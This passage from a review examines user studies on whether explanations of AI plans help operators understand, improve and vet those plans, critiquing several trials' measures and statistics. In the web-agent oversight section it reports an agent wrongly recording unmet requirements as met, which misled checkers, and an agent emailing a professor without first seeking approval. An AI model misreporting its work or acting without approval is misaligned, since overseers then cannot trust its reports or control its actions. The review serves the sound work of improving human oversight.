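An accurate explanation may still not help an operator understand a plan. To test whether explanations help, researchers give one group an explanation and another group less help or none, then compare how the groups do. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers measure.

### Ways to measure understanding

Suppose a nurse has read that the hospital robot leaves the linen behind because its battery is too small. A researcher could use self-report, which takes seconds, and ask her to rate from 1 to 7 how well she understands the plan. A comprehension question takes more work to design. For example, the researcher might ask whether the robot would take the linen if the battery held 11 units instead of 10. The correct answer is no, because all three deliveries need 12 units. A nurse who remembers only that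 the battery is too small may well say yes, even after rating her understanding a 6. The researcher could also let her revise the plan and record the value of her final version.

Self-report is the weakest of these measures. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on a different kind of AI system. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would sort line graphs into two classes. Highlighting on each graph was meant to show which part the AI's answer depended on. The highlighting was fully correct for some participants, but for others it overlapped only 85%, 70% or 55% with the right part. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

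With the worst highlighting, participants got 52.5% of their predictions right, which is close to chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With correct highlighting, they got 69% right and 59% agreed. Each participant gave five ratings of the explanations. These correlated strongly with one another (r = 0.65 to 0.83), so they seem to reflect one general impression, but their correlation with prediction accuracy was at most 0.24.

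The correlations with accuracy were higher, from 0.28 to 0.43, among people with fully correct highlighting. Ratings may therefore predict accuracy slightly better for explanations that a program computes from a planning task, since those are correct whenever the task is. But even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in accuracy.

Research reviewed in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) suggests that a simplified account of a single decision can lead people to overestimate how well they understand the whole system, much as people think they know how a familiar device works until they have to explain it. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), Balepur, Shu and colleagues gave 126 people plans written by language models for answering 300 multi-step questions. The plans people preferred were not reliably the ones that led them to correct answers. In *Evaluating Human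 Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a language model's explanations made people more accurate at judging its plans but hardly changed how much they trusted it.

Self-reports are easy to collect, though, and researchers still use them widely. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a trial with 128 people, perceived understanding and perceived trust both rose when participants saw an explanation. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey of such studies found that results for trust, usability, understanding and task performance often disagree.

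The more objective measures can also overstate understanding. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 23 people with correct highlighting predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, but only 12 of them could say which feature of the graphs the AI used. Good choices don't prove understanding either. The hospital robot has only eight possible combinations of deliveries, so a nurse could find the best round by trying them all, without learning anything about the battery. With 15 goals there are 32,768 combinations, so trial and error is a poor substitute for knowing which goals conflict.

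### Letting people ask which goals conflict

Eifler and colleagues measured how well people chose in their three tasks, which involved planning package deliveries, a family's afternoon and a Mars rover's work. Each goal was worth a number of points, and participants tried to find a plan worth as many points as possible. They selected goals that the plan had to meet, and the system either produced such a plan or reported that none existed. Participants then changed their selection and tried again, for up to 30 minutes.

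Each task had 100 participants. They all used the same tool, but only half could ask questions, which the system answered with the relevant conflicts (see "How can a system say what would change if a constraint were relaxed?"). Everyone received £5, plus up to £2.50 depending on the value of their best plan.

People who could ask questions had a higher average value at every point in all three tasks, but the advantage varied in size. The table gives the p-values for the difference in averages. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

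| Task | Minimal conflicts | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family's afternoon | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Package deliveries | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In the family task, the group with explanations had a significant advantage throughout. In the package task, both groups improved at a similar rate at first, but the group without explanations then slowed down, and the difference became significant at about 15 minutes. In the rover task, the group with explanations pulled ahead early, and the other group later caught up.

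Eifler and colleagues think that experience with the tool mattered more in the rover task, which combined limited resources with time windows and had the most conflicts. Participants were invited back from one task to the next, and those who returned did better on the rover task than newcomers. Among returning participants, the advantage of explanations was larger than in the whole sample, but still not significant (p = 0.40 after 30 minutes). Across the three tasks, the gain from explanations shrinks as the number of conflicts rises, possibly because each answer covers a smaller part of a bigger problem. With so few tasks, however, the difference could equally be due to familiarity, since most people have some idea of how to fit a shopping trip around a child's music lesson, but few have scheduled a rover.

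Participants rated the helpfulness of the explanations at about 6 out of 7 in all three tasks, with a similar spread in each. The ratings were as high for the rover task, where the explanations gave participants no measurable advantage by the end, as for the family task, where they did. A researcher could not have detected this difference from the ratings alone.

The three tasks also shared many participants, so their results are not independent. About 75% of the participants took part in two of the tasks and 50% in all three, always in the same group. If the explanation group happened to contain more capable people, it would have had an advantage in each task.

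Eifler and colleagues acknowledge that a planner given the points could have found the best plan by itself. They used points because participants had no preferences of their own about a fictional family's afternoon. But in a hospital, the nurse may need the explanation because nobody has decided how much the linen matters. The trial supports the claim that people who know what they want can use conflicts to get more of it, but whether conflicts also help people work out what they want is still open.

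### The people who asked nothing

Excluding the people who never asked a question could bias these results. Eifler and colleagues report a dropout rate of 25% among first-time users of the tool and zero among returning users. The other group had no questions available to ask, so none of its members could be excluded for this reason.

Excluding participants from only one group can make useless explanations appear to help. Suppose the explanations have no effect, and in each group three-quarters of the people make an effort and reach 70% of the maximum value, while the rest are half-hearted and reach 50%. Both groups then average 65%. If the half-hearted people in the explanation group ask no questions and are excluded for that reason, that group's average rises to 70%, 5 points above the other group's.

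The real bias may well be smaller. Eifler and colleagues also removed people from both groups who had not seriously attempted the study, so many half-hearted participants would have left the comparison group too. Some of those who asked nothing may have been doing well without help, and excluding them would have made the explanations look worse. The two groups were also level after 9 minutes of the package task, whereas a generally abler group would probably have led from the start. But a more persistent group might pull ahead only later, as the group with explanations did. The exclusion could therefore account for part of the gain, but the published results aren't enough to work out how much.

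Comparing all participants by their randomly assigned group, including those who never asked, would remove this bias. The result would also be more useful to a hospital, where some nurses will use the system and others will ignore it.

### Conversation against templates

Fouilhé and colleagues cited this earlier trial as evidence that conflict explanations work, so they did not include a group without explanations. They tested whether a conversation with a language model improves on fixed sentences (see "How are formal explanations turned into conversation?"). Their 131 participants had 15 minutes to fit as many valuable activities as possible into another family's day, with a bonus of up to £5 for good plans. Participants knew that the best possible plan was worth 27 points.

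| | Conversation | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Mean value reached | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Found the best plan | 10 | 9 |
| Mean time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |

The difference of 0.3 points is not significant. Scores varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of more than 4 points, so the data are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 1.2 points for templates to one of about 1.8 for conversation. A large benefit from conversation is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The chat ran on GPT-4.1-mini, which is much less capable than current models, and a better model might summarize the 224 conflicts better.

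People in the conversation group seemed to reach good plans in fewer attempts, but the difference was again not statistically significant. They were not measurably quicker, and Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that they may have spent longer on each attempt. Needing fewer attempts would be useful if each plan took an hour to compute, but in this trial it made no difference to the result.

The conversation group nevertheless gave higher ratings on every question. The difference was significant for two questions, which asked whether the explanations had helped participants improve their plans and had made the task less difficult. As in the rover task, participants felt helped but did not perform measurably better.

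Fouilhé and colleagues also compared how many questions each person asked with the value that person reached. In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to do better (r = 0.33, p = 0.007), but there was no significant relationship in the template group (r = −0.16). They take this as a sign that people benefit more from conversation when they engage with it.

The correlation doesn't show that asking questions caused the higher values, because participants decided for themselves how many to ask. Someone who badly wants the bonus may ask more questions, but also try more combinations and check the list of goals more carefully, so her score would rise with her number of questions even if the answers were useless. Success may also lead to more questions, if participants who are doing well enjoy the task and keep asking. Counting questions per attempt, which partly allows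 for persistence, lowers the correlation from 0.33 to 0.25, and even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in value. To find out whether asking helps, researchers would have to vary the number of questions themselves, for instance by letting a random half of the participants ask 5 questions and the other half 20.

This analysis also left out people who never used the explanations, but it did so in both groups, which is fairer than excluding them from only one. The exclusion could still distort the comparison if buttons with suggested questions drew in less motivated people who would have ignored a menu.

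### Schedules for two households

In other trials, researchers have tested explanations that compare a plan with an alternative (see "How can a system answer 'why this rather than that'?"), but have recorded only what people thought of them. Liu, McAreavey and Liu (2024), in *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning*, built a planner for homes where the price of electricity changes every hour. It schedules a washing machine, a dryer, a dishwasher, an electric car and a battery for a week at the lowest cost. The 128 participants judged schedules for two fictional householders. Alice works office hours, and Bob works nights and has tighter requirements.

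One group saw only the recommended schedules. The other could also add a requirement, such as running the dishwasher on a particular evening, and see the best schedule that met it and how much that schedule would add to the bill. Afterwards, everyone rated the recommended schedules from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Householder | With explanations | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | Alice | 5.58 | 5.22 | 0.055 |
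| Easy to understand | Bob | 5.33 | 5.08 | 0.169 |
| Satisfaction | Alice | 5.72 | 5.34 | 0.033 |
| Satisfaction | Bob | 5.63 | 5.02 | 0.010 |
| Usefulness | Alice | 5.94 | 5.57 | 0.029 |
| Usefulness | Bob | 5.58 | 5.20 | 0.076 |

Explanations significantly raised satisfaction for both householders. People who received them also found the schedules slightly easier to understand, but that difference was not significant for either householder. This result is awkward because explanations are supposed to produce understanding.

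Even the evidence for an effect on satisfaction is weaker than it looks. The tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the direction the researchers expected. Two-tailed tests, which also allow for explanations making things worse, would double each p-value and leave only satisfaction with Bob's schedule below 0.05. A common correction for the risk of a chance finding across six comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008, and none of the six results meets that threshold.

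The group with explanations also spent much longer on the study, with a median time of 55 minutes compared with 15 minutes for the group without. Participants had to ask at least five questions about each householder before they could continue, and the planner took an average of 117.5 seconds to compute each answer. The higher ratings might come from the explanations or from the extra time people had to get used to the schedules. Waiting time was the most common complaint, and some questions went unanswered because the planner ran out of computing budget.

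Participants' written comments are closer to evidence of understanding than their ratings. In the group without explanations, 2 people thought a cheaper schedule was possible for Alice and 5 thought so for Bob. They were mistaken, since the planner had minimised the cost, but Liu and colleagues had not asked participants directly whether a cheaper schedule existed. For Bob, 13 comments in this group questioned the timing of individual tasks, compared with 3 about time windows in the explanation group. For Alice, the count was 6 in each group.

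Some people who had explanations noticed something more important. The planner had no rule that the dryer should run after the washing machine. Liu and colleagues had left this out to simplify the study and save computing time. The explanations could say what a change would cost but not that the task lacked a rule, and it took someone who does laundry to see it. (Trials that test whether explanations help people notice such faults are the subject of "Do explanations help people catch a bad plan?")

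### A comparison with the answer already in view

Krarup and colleagues tested their system on 20 volunteers, most of them students, engineers, programmers or researchers. The volunteers imagined working in the warehouse with the robots Tom and Jerry and asked questions about the robots' plan until they were satisfied or no longer found asking useful. For 10 of them, the system showed its full comparison of the original and hypothetical plans. The other 10 saw the same two plans without the coloured differences or the highlighted costs.

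The median rating on a standard scale of satisfaction with explanations was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. The first group also asked more questions, an average of 5.1 compared with 3.7, and spent about three minutes longer.

Both groups received the hypothetical plan, so the trial can't show whether such a plan helps people. It tested only whether people like having the differences pointed out, and they seem to. It also measured only opinions, on a scale that, as Baer and colleagues note, nobody has properly validated.

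Krarup and colleagues report t = 5.57 and p = 0.0000001, but that p-value is too small for a trial of 20 people. With that sample size, the same t would give a p-value of about 0.00003, so the test appears to have counted every answer on the scale as if it came from a different person. A volunteer who likes the system will tend to agree with every favourable statement about it, so eight answers from one volunteer are much weaker evidence than answers from eight people.

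The volunteers' written comments may be more useful than their scores. They liked seeing how a change affected the plan, but several wanted more explanation. One asked for the rules behind the plan, and another for the logic that led to a particular action. Two participants in the smart-home trial similarly wanted to know the reasoning behind the AI's choices. A side-by-side comparison shows the consequences of an alternative, but doesn't explain why the system made its choices, as these people wanted.

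### Directions through an unfamiliar place

A route-finding experiment gives stronger evidence that words can improve what people do. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) used 24 maps of a simple dungeon with a hidden treasure. Fifty people who could see each whole map wrote a total of 1,200 messages to help a partner who would see only nearby squares.

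To rank the messages, the researchers had a language model turn each one into instructions for a simulated player and ran the player through the map several times. The score was

U = −αR − βL + γS,

where R is the average number of times the player had to go back to the message for new instructions, L is the length of its shortest successful path, S is the share of attempts that reached the treasure, and α, β and γ are weights. From these scores they picked a good, a medium and a bad message for each map.

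Another 150 people searched for the treasure with one message per map, and a separate group of 50 searched without messages. People with messages took 7.7 fewer steps on average (95% interval 6.1 to 9.1). Raising message quality by one level, from bad to medium or from medium to good, saved another 3.7 steps (3.0 to 4.3).

The effect of message quality is the better supported of these findings. Each person received equal numbers of good, medium and bad messages, so differences between people can't explain it. The comparison with no message combines two experiments whose participants were recruited separately and may have differed in other ways. Its result is also unsurprising, since the player learns something from a message such as "top-left corner" that she couldn't otherwise know.

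Ratings matched performance in this case. Another fifty people rated how helpful the messages were, and they rated the good ones highest and the bad ones lowest. But they could see each map and compare three messages for it. An operator who has seen only one explanation, for a plan she didn't make, has much less information for rating it.

Zhou and colleagues also found that people needed about 25 steps when a message told them which moves to make, compared with 34 when it didn't. On difficult maps, however, messages that gave only moves received lower ratings. Ratings did not drop for messages that also mentioned a landmark or the treasure's position, which can help a player recover after miscounting her steps.

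People wrote all of these messages, and the messages explain how to reach a goal, not why one route is better than another, so they are indirect evidence about reasons for plans. They do suggest that an explanation is more robust if it tells the listener what the actions are for. If the nurse has to take over the hospital robot's round by hand and finds a corridor closed, a list of turns won't help her, but she can find another route if she knows which ward needs the medicine.

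### What the trials have in common

| Trial | Participants | What the comparison group had | Performance | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eifler and colleagues, goal conflicts | 100 per task | The same tool without questions | Better in two of three tasks | About 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in every task |
| Fouilhé and colleagues, conversation | 131 | The same conflicts in fixed sentences | No significant difference | Conversation more helpful |
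| Liu and colleagues, smart home | 128 | The schedule only | Not measured | More satisfied; not significantly easier to understand |
| Krarup and colleagues, warehouse | 20 | The same two plans without highlighting | Not measured | More satisfied |
| Zhou and colleagues, route-finding | 50 without messages, 150 with | No message, or a worse one | Shorter routes | Better messages more helpful |

People gave favourable ratings in all five trials, whether or not they performed better. Researchers should therefore expect favourable ratings for almost any reasonable explanation, and can't use them to tell whether an explanation works.

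Performance improved when the explanation gave people information that the comparison group lacked, such as which goals conflict or where the treasure is, but not measurably when both groups had the same information in different forms. The trial of diagrams by Kumar and colleagues only partly fits this pattern, because the diagrams significantly improved people's answers but not their repairs. On this evidence, a hospital would gain more from making sure the nurse can find out which deliveries conflict than from having a chatbot tell her. However, the pattern rests on a handful of trials with different tasks, and the rover task is an exception, where people had the extra information but did no better in the end.

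The evidence that explanations improve choices is also stronger than the evidence that they improve understanding. Eifler and colleagues infer better understanding from better plans, but participants could have used the answers only to search for a plan, dropping the least valuable goal in each conflict without working out why the goals conflicted. None of the five trials asked people to predict what the planner would do if a limit changed. A few such questions, for example whether an 11th unit of battery would get the linen delivered, would have tested whether participants could explain the plans they had found.

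## Do explanations help people catch a bad plan?

In most of the trials described so far, people used explanations to improve a plan. Many operators have a narrower job, which is to accept or stop a finished plan. An explanation helps them only if it makes bad plans easier to tell from good ones. If it makes every plan look better, it can do harm.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers have studied over-reliance (accepting a bad plan) more than under-reliance (rejecting a good one), but according to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), under-reliance can do as much damage. For example, the ward gets no medicine from the robot if a nurse rejects a good round, or if she approves one that breaks down halfway.

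Suppose the hospital robot proposes 100 rounds over several months, 80 good and 20 bad. The table shows what a nurse might do without explanations and with two kinds of explanation.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| Bad plans accepted (of 20) | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| All plans accepted | 70 | 76 | 76 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 88 | 64 |
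| Under-reliance | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 20% | 80% |

Both explanations raise the number of accepted plans from 70 to 76. A researcher who measured only how many plans the nurse accepts would conclude that the explanations work equally well, although A makes her decisions much better and B makes them worse. Trust questionnaires have the same weakness. An average rating of 5 out of 7 could come from someone who trusts only the good plans or from someone who trusts all of them fairly well.

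The acceptance gap, a simple measure of calibrated reliance, is the share of good plans a person accepts minus the share of bad plans they accept. Without explanations, the nurse's gap is 75% − 50% = 25 percentage points. Explanation A widens it to 70 points. With explanation B it is −5, so she accepts bad plans slightly more often than good ones. The gap is zero for anyone who accepts every plan or rejects every plan.

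### Judging a robot's route

The experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that explanations can widen this gap. They recruited 106 people online and kept the 99 who passed comprehension checks. Each participant judged a robot's routes through a building using a list of prices for travel time ($1 per second, for example), collisions and intruding on people's space. In half the scenarios, the robot's route was the best one at those prices. In the other half, the planner had used different, randomly chosen priorities. Participants said whether the route was the best available and how confident they were.

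All 99 people saw the route on a map, with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also saw trade-off explanations, which described up to three alternative routes and what each would gain and lose (see "How can a system answer 'why this rather than that'?").

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% interval 2.03 to 7.12). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so people were not right 3.8 times as often, although the paper's discussion puts it that way. The statistical model behind this figure can be converted into probabilities. It gives the logarithm of the odds as

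x = 0.75 − 1.01m + 1.34e,

where m is 1 if the planner had the wrong priorities and e is 1 if the participant saw explanations. Otherwise they are 0. The probability of a correct answer is then 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), where this second e is the mathematical constant 2.718. For a typical participant and scenario, the results are roughly as follows.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
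|---|---|---|
| Route matches the priorities | 68% correct | 89% correct |
| Route doesn't match them | 44% correct | 75% correct |

Without explanations, people accepted 68% of the good routes and 56% of the bad ones, a gap of 12 points. With explanations, they accepted 89% of the good routes and 25% of the bad ones, a gap of 64 points, so both under-reliance and over-reliance fell.

The hospital robot's routes show how an explanation can help someone catch a bad plan. Using the travel times and collision figures given earlier, a nurse who counts a collision as equal to 120 minutes of delay would score the main corridor at 10 + 0.10 × 120 = 22 and the basement at 14 + 0.05 × 120 = 20, where lower is better. She should therefore reject the corridor. But if she sees only the corridor's figures, she has to search the map for a route with a lower score. An explanation that also gives the basement's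 figures lets her compare the two routes with a short calculation instead.

Participants in the study by Sukkerd and colleagues could have answered correctly without learning much about how the planner worked. The researchers treat correct answers as a sign of understanding, but their result is stronger evidence that the explanations help people catch bad plans.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Without explanations, they rated their confidence at about 2.8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, for both types of route, although they were right much less often about the bad ones. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points, and this increase was at least partly justified because accuracy rose too.

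All the bad routes in this study were bad because the planner had the wrong priorities. Its map and estimates were right, and the system computed the explanations correctly from them. If the map had been out of date, the comparison could have made a blocked corridor look like an excellent choice.

Half the routes in the study were also bad, whereas a working planner mostly produces good ones. Suppose only 10 plans in 100 were bad and people judged them as accurately as they did there. Without explanations, an operator would reject about 4 bad plans and 29 good ones. With explanations, she would reject about 7 bad plans and 10 good ones, which is a large improvement, but more than half of her rejections would still be mistakes.

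### Plans that look fine

Language-model agents usually show people a plan in ordinary English. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how easily people spot faults in such plans, using 248 participants and an agent built on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote plans for six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. The researchers considered three of the plans flawed. Participants were randomly assigned to edit the plans, supervise the agent's actions, do both or do neither. They all said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

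In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The agent's plan put both transactions in the same main step. The agent could take only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

The table shows the results for the 63 people who could neither edit nor supervise.

| Task | Researchers' view of the plan | People who trusted it | Agent succeeded |
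|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | good | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | good | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | good | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones, an acceptance gap of about one point.

The researchers' ratings are open to question, though. The "flawed" credit card plan usually worked, while the "good" trip plan almost always failed because the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The fault in the currency plan is also hard to see without knowing how this agent turns steps into actions, which participants had learned only from a short tutorial. But people's trust didn't match the agent's results any better than it matched the ratings. The agent's success rate ranged from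 0% to 98% depending on the plan, yet 79% to 94% of people trusted each plan.

When people could edit the plans, some noticed the fault in the currency plan, and the agent's success rate on that task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing made the three good plans worse on average. The success rate for setting alarms fell from 95% to 75% among people who could edit but not supervise. One participant reported having "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Supervising the agent's actions raised the success rate on the trip task from 6% to 23%. Neither editing nor supervising made people's trust better match the quality of the plans or results, and both took more effort.

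The study also shows why average trust is a poor measure. People more inclined to trust machines in general reported much more trust in the agent (r = 0.70) but were slightly worse at judging whether it had succeeded (r = −0.17).

GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, which would avoid many of these mistakes. Operators would then have fewer bad plans to catch, but the remaining ones wouldn't necessarily be easier to recognise. Participants saw no explanation beyond the plan itself, so the study shows that a readable plan isn't enough, but it doesn't show that explanations fail.

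### Explanations that include the answer

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* compared plans with and without explanations. Its 30 participants judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional planner, and these were all correct. The others came from GPT-4o, and half of them were wrong. Each participant saw two plans from each version of the system.

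People judged GPT-4o's two plans correctly 76% of the time without explanations and 88% of the time with them (an average of 1.52 and 1.76 plans, p = 0.020). Their trust in the planner did not change significantly. However, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and stated in each one whether the plan was right. If it was wrong, they named the broken rule or the ball that ended up in the wrong room. Participants without explanations had to decide before they learned the answer, so the improvement is not clear evidence that explanations help people evaluate a language model's plans.

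The improvement therefore shows that a correct verdict with a reason is better than nothing, but not that people would benefit from GPT-4o's own account of its plan, which might present the mistake as correct. More surprisingly, people who had just read the correct verdict still got 12% of their decisions wrong. They were wrong just as often about the conventional planner's plans, all of which they should have accepted.

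In another version, participants chose a step from which GPT-4o would rewrite the plan. Their trust afterwards was higher than with the basic version (4.45 compared with 3.85 out of 7), but they judged fewer plans correctly (1.38 compared with 1.52 out of 2). Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may have assumed a revised plan had been corrected, and so checked it less carefully.

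### Checking an agent's finished work

Operators may also have to check what an agent has already done. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. All the participants worked for a large technology company. (For people who supervise machines as part of their job, see "Do explanations help trained operators at work?")

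In the first study, participants used the unmodified system, which showed them the plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

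The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each design came with different questions, which may account for some of the difference. The participants' comments are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can visit the right website, look for the right prices and still misread one of them.

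The researchers then built a new screen around the list of requirements and assumptions and compared it with the original. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a question mark if this was unknown or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement led to the relevant part of the agent's record. Every participant used both screens and saw two correct and two wrong answers on each.

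The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Original screen | New screen | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when an error was found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

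The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected on the original screen. Judging by the published averages, participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers on each screen, so they did not catch more errors.

The change in confidence may be the most worrying result. On the original screen, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.6) than when they accepted a correct one (5.0), so an operator who double-checked whenever she felt unsure would have caught some of her mistakes. On the new screen, confidence was almost the same in both cases (4.8 and 4.7), so feeling unsure was no longer a sign that she had made a mistake.

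With only 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which is consistent with anything from a moderate decline to a large improvement. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it.

The green ticks probably contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own record, and if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, they gave it a tick. This made the test realistic, since a program that summarises an agent's work can easily repeat its false claims. It also meant that some of the explanations supported the errors that participants were supposed to find. (Agents can also give reasons that had no influence on their choices; see "Does a language model's stated rationale give the real reason for its plan?")

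### Prompts, editing tools and approval

If people accept plans too easily, a system could make them stop and think. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans had a planted fault, such as a missing step. Before giving their verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

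People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" question more helpful.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, ranked the four groups in the reverse order, with the assumptions group least accurate. The task result was also reversed, with people appearing to do better on faulty plans than on good ones. Such a complete reversal suggests that the analysis may have swapped right and wrong answers. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence for either prompt.

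More advanced editing tools don't guarantee better plans either. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at a research laboratory to repair plans that divided a question among several AI agents. With the basic tools, participants could edit individual steps or ask a language model to rewrite the whole plan. The advanced tools could also rewrite part of the plan, or merge or split steps automatically. They reduced some of the effort, but participants made slightly better plans with the basic tools.

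These participants were experienced users who said at the start that they didn't particularly trust language models and usually checked their output. During sessions of 70 to 171 minutes, they came to trust the automatic editing more. They also became tired and began to accept plausible results without checking them. An operator who reviews plans all day might do the same, and a half-hour study would probably miss it.

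After a fault is noticed, someone still has to correct it. In a separate test without human participants, the researchers gave a language model faulty plans for maths problems, with instructions for repairing them. The repaired plans produced the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only about 55% of the time when it rewrote just the selected part.

Since people can't check everything carefully, it matters which decisions a system asks them to approve. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students delegate five tasks to OpenClaw, an agent that can use files and send messages. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without showing the student the email first. Students trusted the agent least on this task (3.10 out of 5), and their wish to be asked for approval was strongest (4.65). One student had told the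 agent to send the email and still thought it should have paused.

The students were much less concerned when the agent chose which version of an assignment to submit, although the researchers had rated this task as having the most at stake. Their wish for approval was only 2.40, probably because they could still check the file before submitting it. This suggests that operators mainly want to approve actions that affect other people and can't be undone. Asking only about those actions would leave more time for each decision. But the study measured only what people wanted, and someone who is asked to approve an email may still overlook a mistake in it.

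### Why did some explanations help?

The trade-off explanations helped people reject bad routes, but the redesigned screen for the web agent did not help them catch more errors. The results might differ because the studies differed in whether people had a real alternative to compare with, whether they had a clear standard of correctness, and whether the explanation itself could be wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) helps test these possibilities, although it did not study planning. People answered questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. With only the AI's answer, they agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and found the right answer 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. Explanations written by a language model raised these figures to 89.2% and 47.5%, while experts' explanations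 raised them to 68.3% and 36.2%.

| Study | Real alternative | Clear standard | Could the explanation be wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sukkerd and colleagues | Yes, other routes | Yes, a price list | No | Caught more bad routes |
| *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* | No | Yes, the rules and the goal | No | More correct judgements |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new screen | No | Yes, one right answer | Yes | Caught no more errors |
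| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Yes, the other answers | Yes, one right answer | Yes | Caught more errors |

A clear standard for judging plans is not enough for people to catch the bad ones. People who judged routes without explanations had the same price list as everyone else but recognised only 44% of the bad routes. The questions for the web agent also had definite answers. An unclear standard can still make judging harder. In the first study of the web agent, the aquarium's prices varied from day to day, and participants disagreed about which to use.

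An alternative seems to help when people know what it would lead to. The system calculated this for the robot's routes, whereas the "what if" question about writing plans left people to imagine it, and they did no better than people with no prompt. Everyone who took the law-school questions could see the other possible answers, but without explanations they rarely switched to the right one. Explanations can also help without an alternative, as those of the ball-carrying robot's plans did by pointing to the exact mistake.

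Whether an explanation could be wrong accounts for three of the four results. Explanations that were always correct helped, and false ticks did not. The exception is the law-school questions, where the language model's explanations could be wrong but still helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones.

A better account may be that an explanation helps when people can check it easily and the check gives different results for good and bad plans. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly proposes judging a justification by whether it helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not the AI was right. In the route experiment, people could compare the totals using their own prices. On a law-school question, they can compare each step of an argument with the passage in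 front of them. But to check a green tick, they had to go back through the agent's record or search the web themselves. The impression that a process is reasonable is even less useful, because the same process can produce good and bad results.

This account fits all four studies, but none varied how easy an explanation was to check while keeping everything else the same. The studies also differed in their participants, tasks and AI systems, so other accounts of the results remain possible.

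If the account is right, the wording of the hospital robot's explanation matters a great deal. "The round needs 9 units and the battery holds 10" gives the nurse two figures to check, and if she knows that the gauge is faulty, she can question the 10. "This round makes good use of the battery" gives her no figures to check and could describe almost any round.

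## Do explanations help trained operators at work?

Most participants in the trials described so far were volunteers who used a system for an hour or two. Unlike them, a nurse who supervises the hospital robot every day knows the ward, has other work to do, and has to deal with the consequences if the medicine doesn't arrive.

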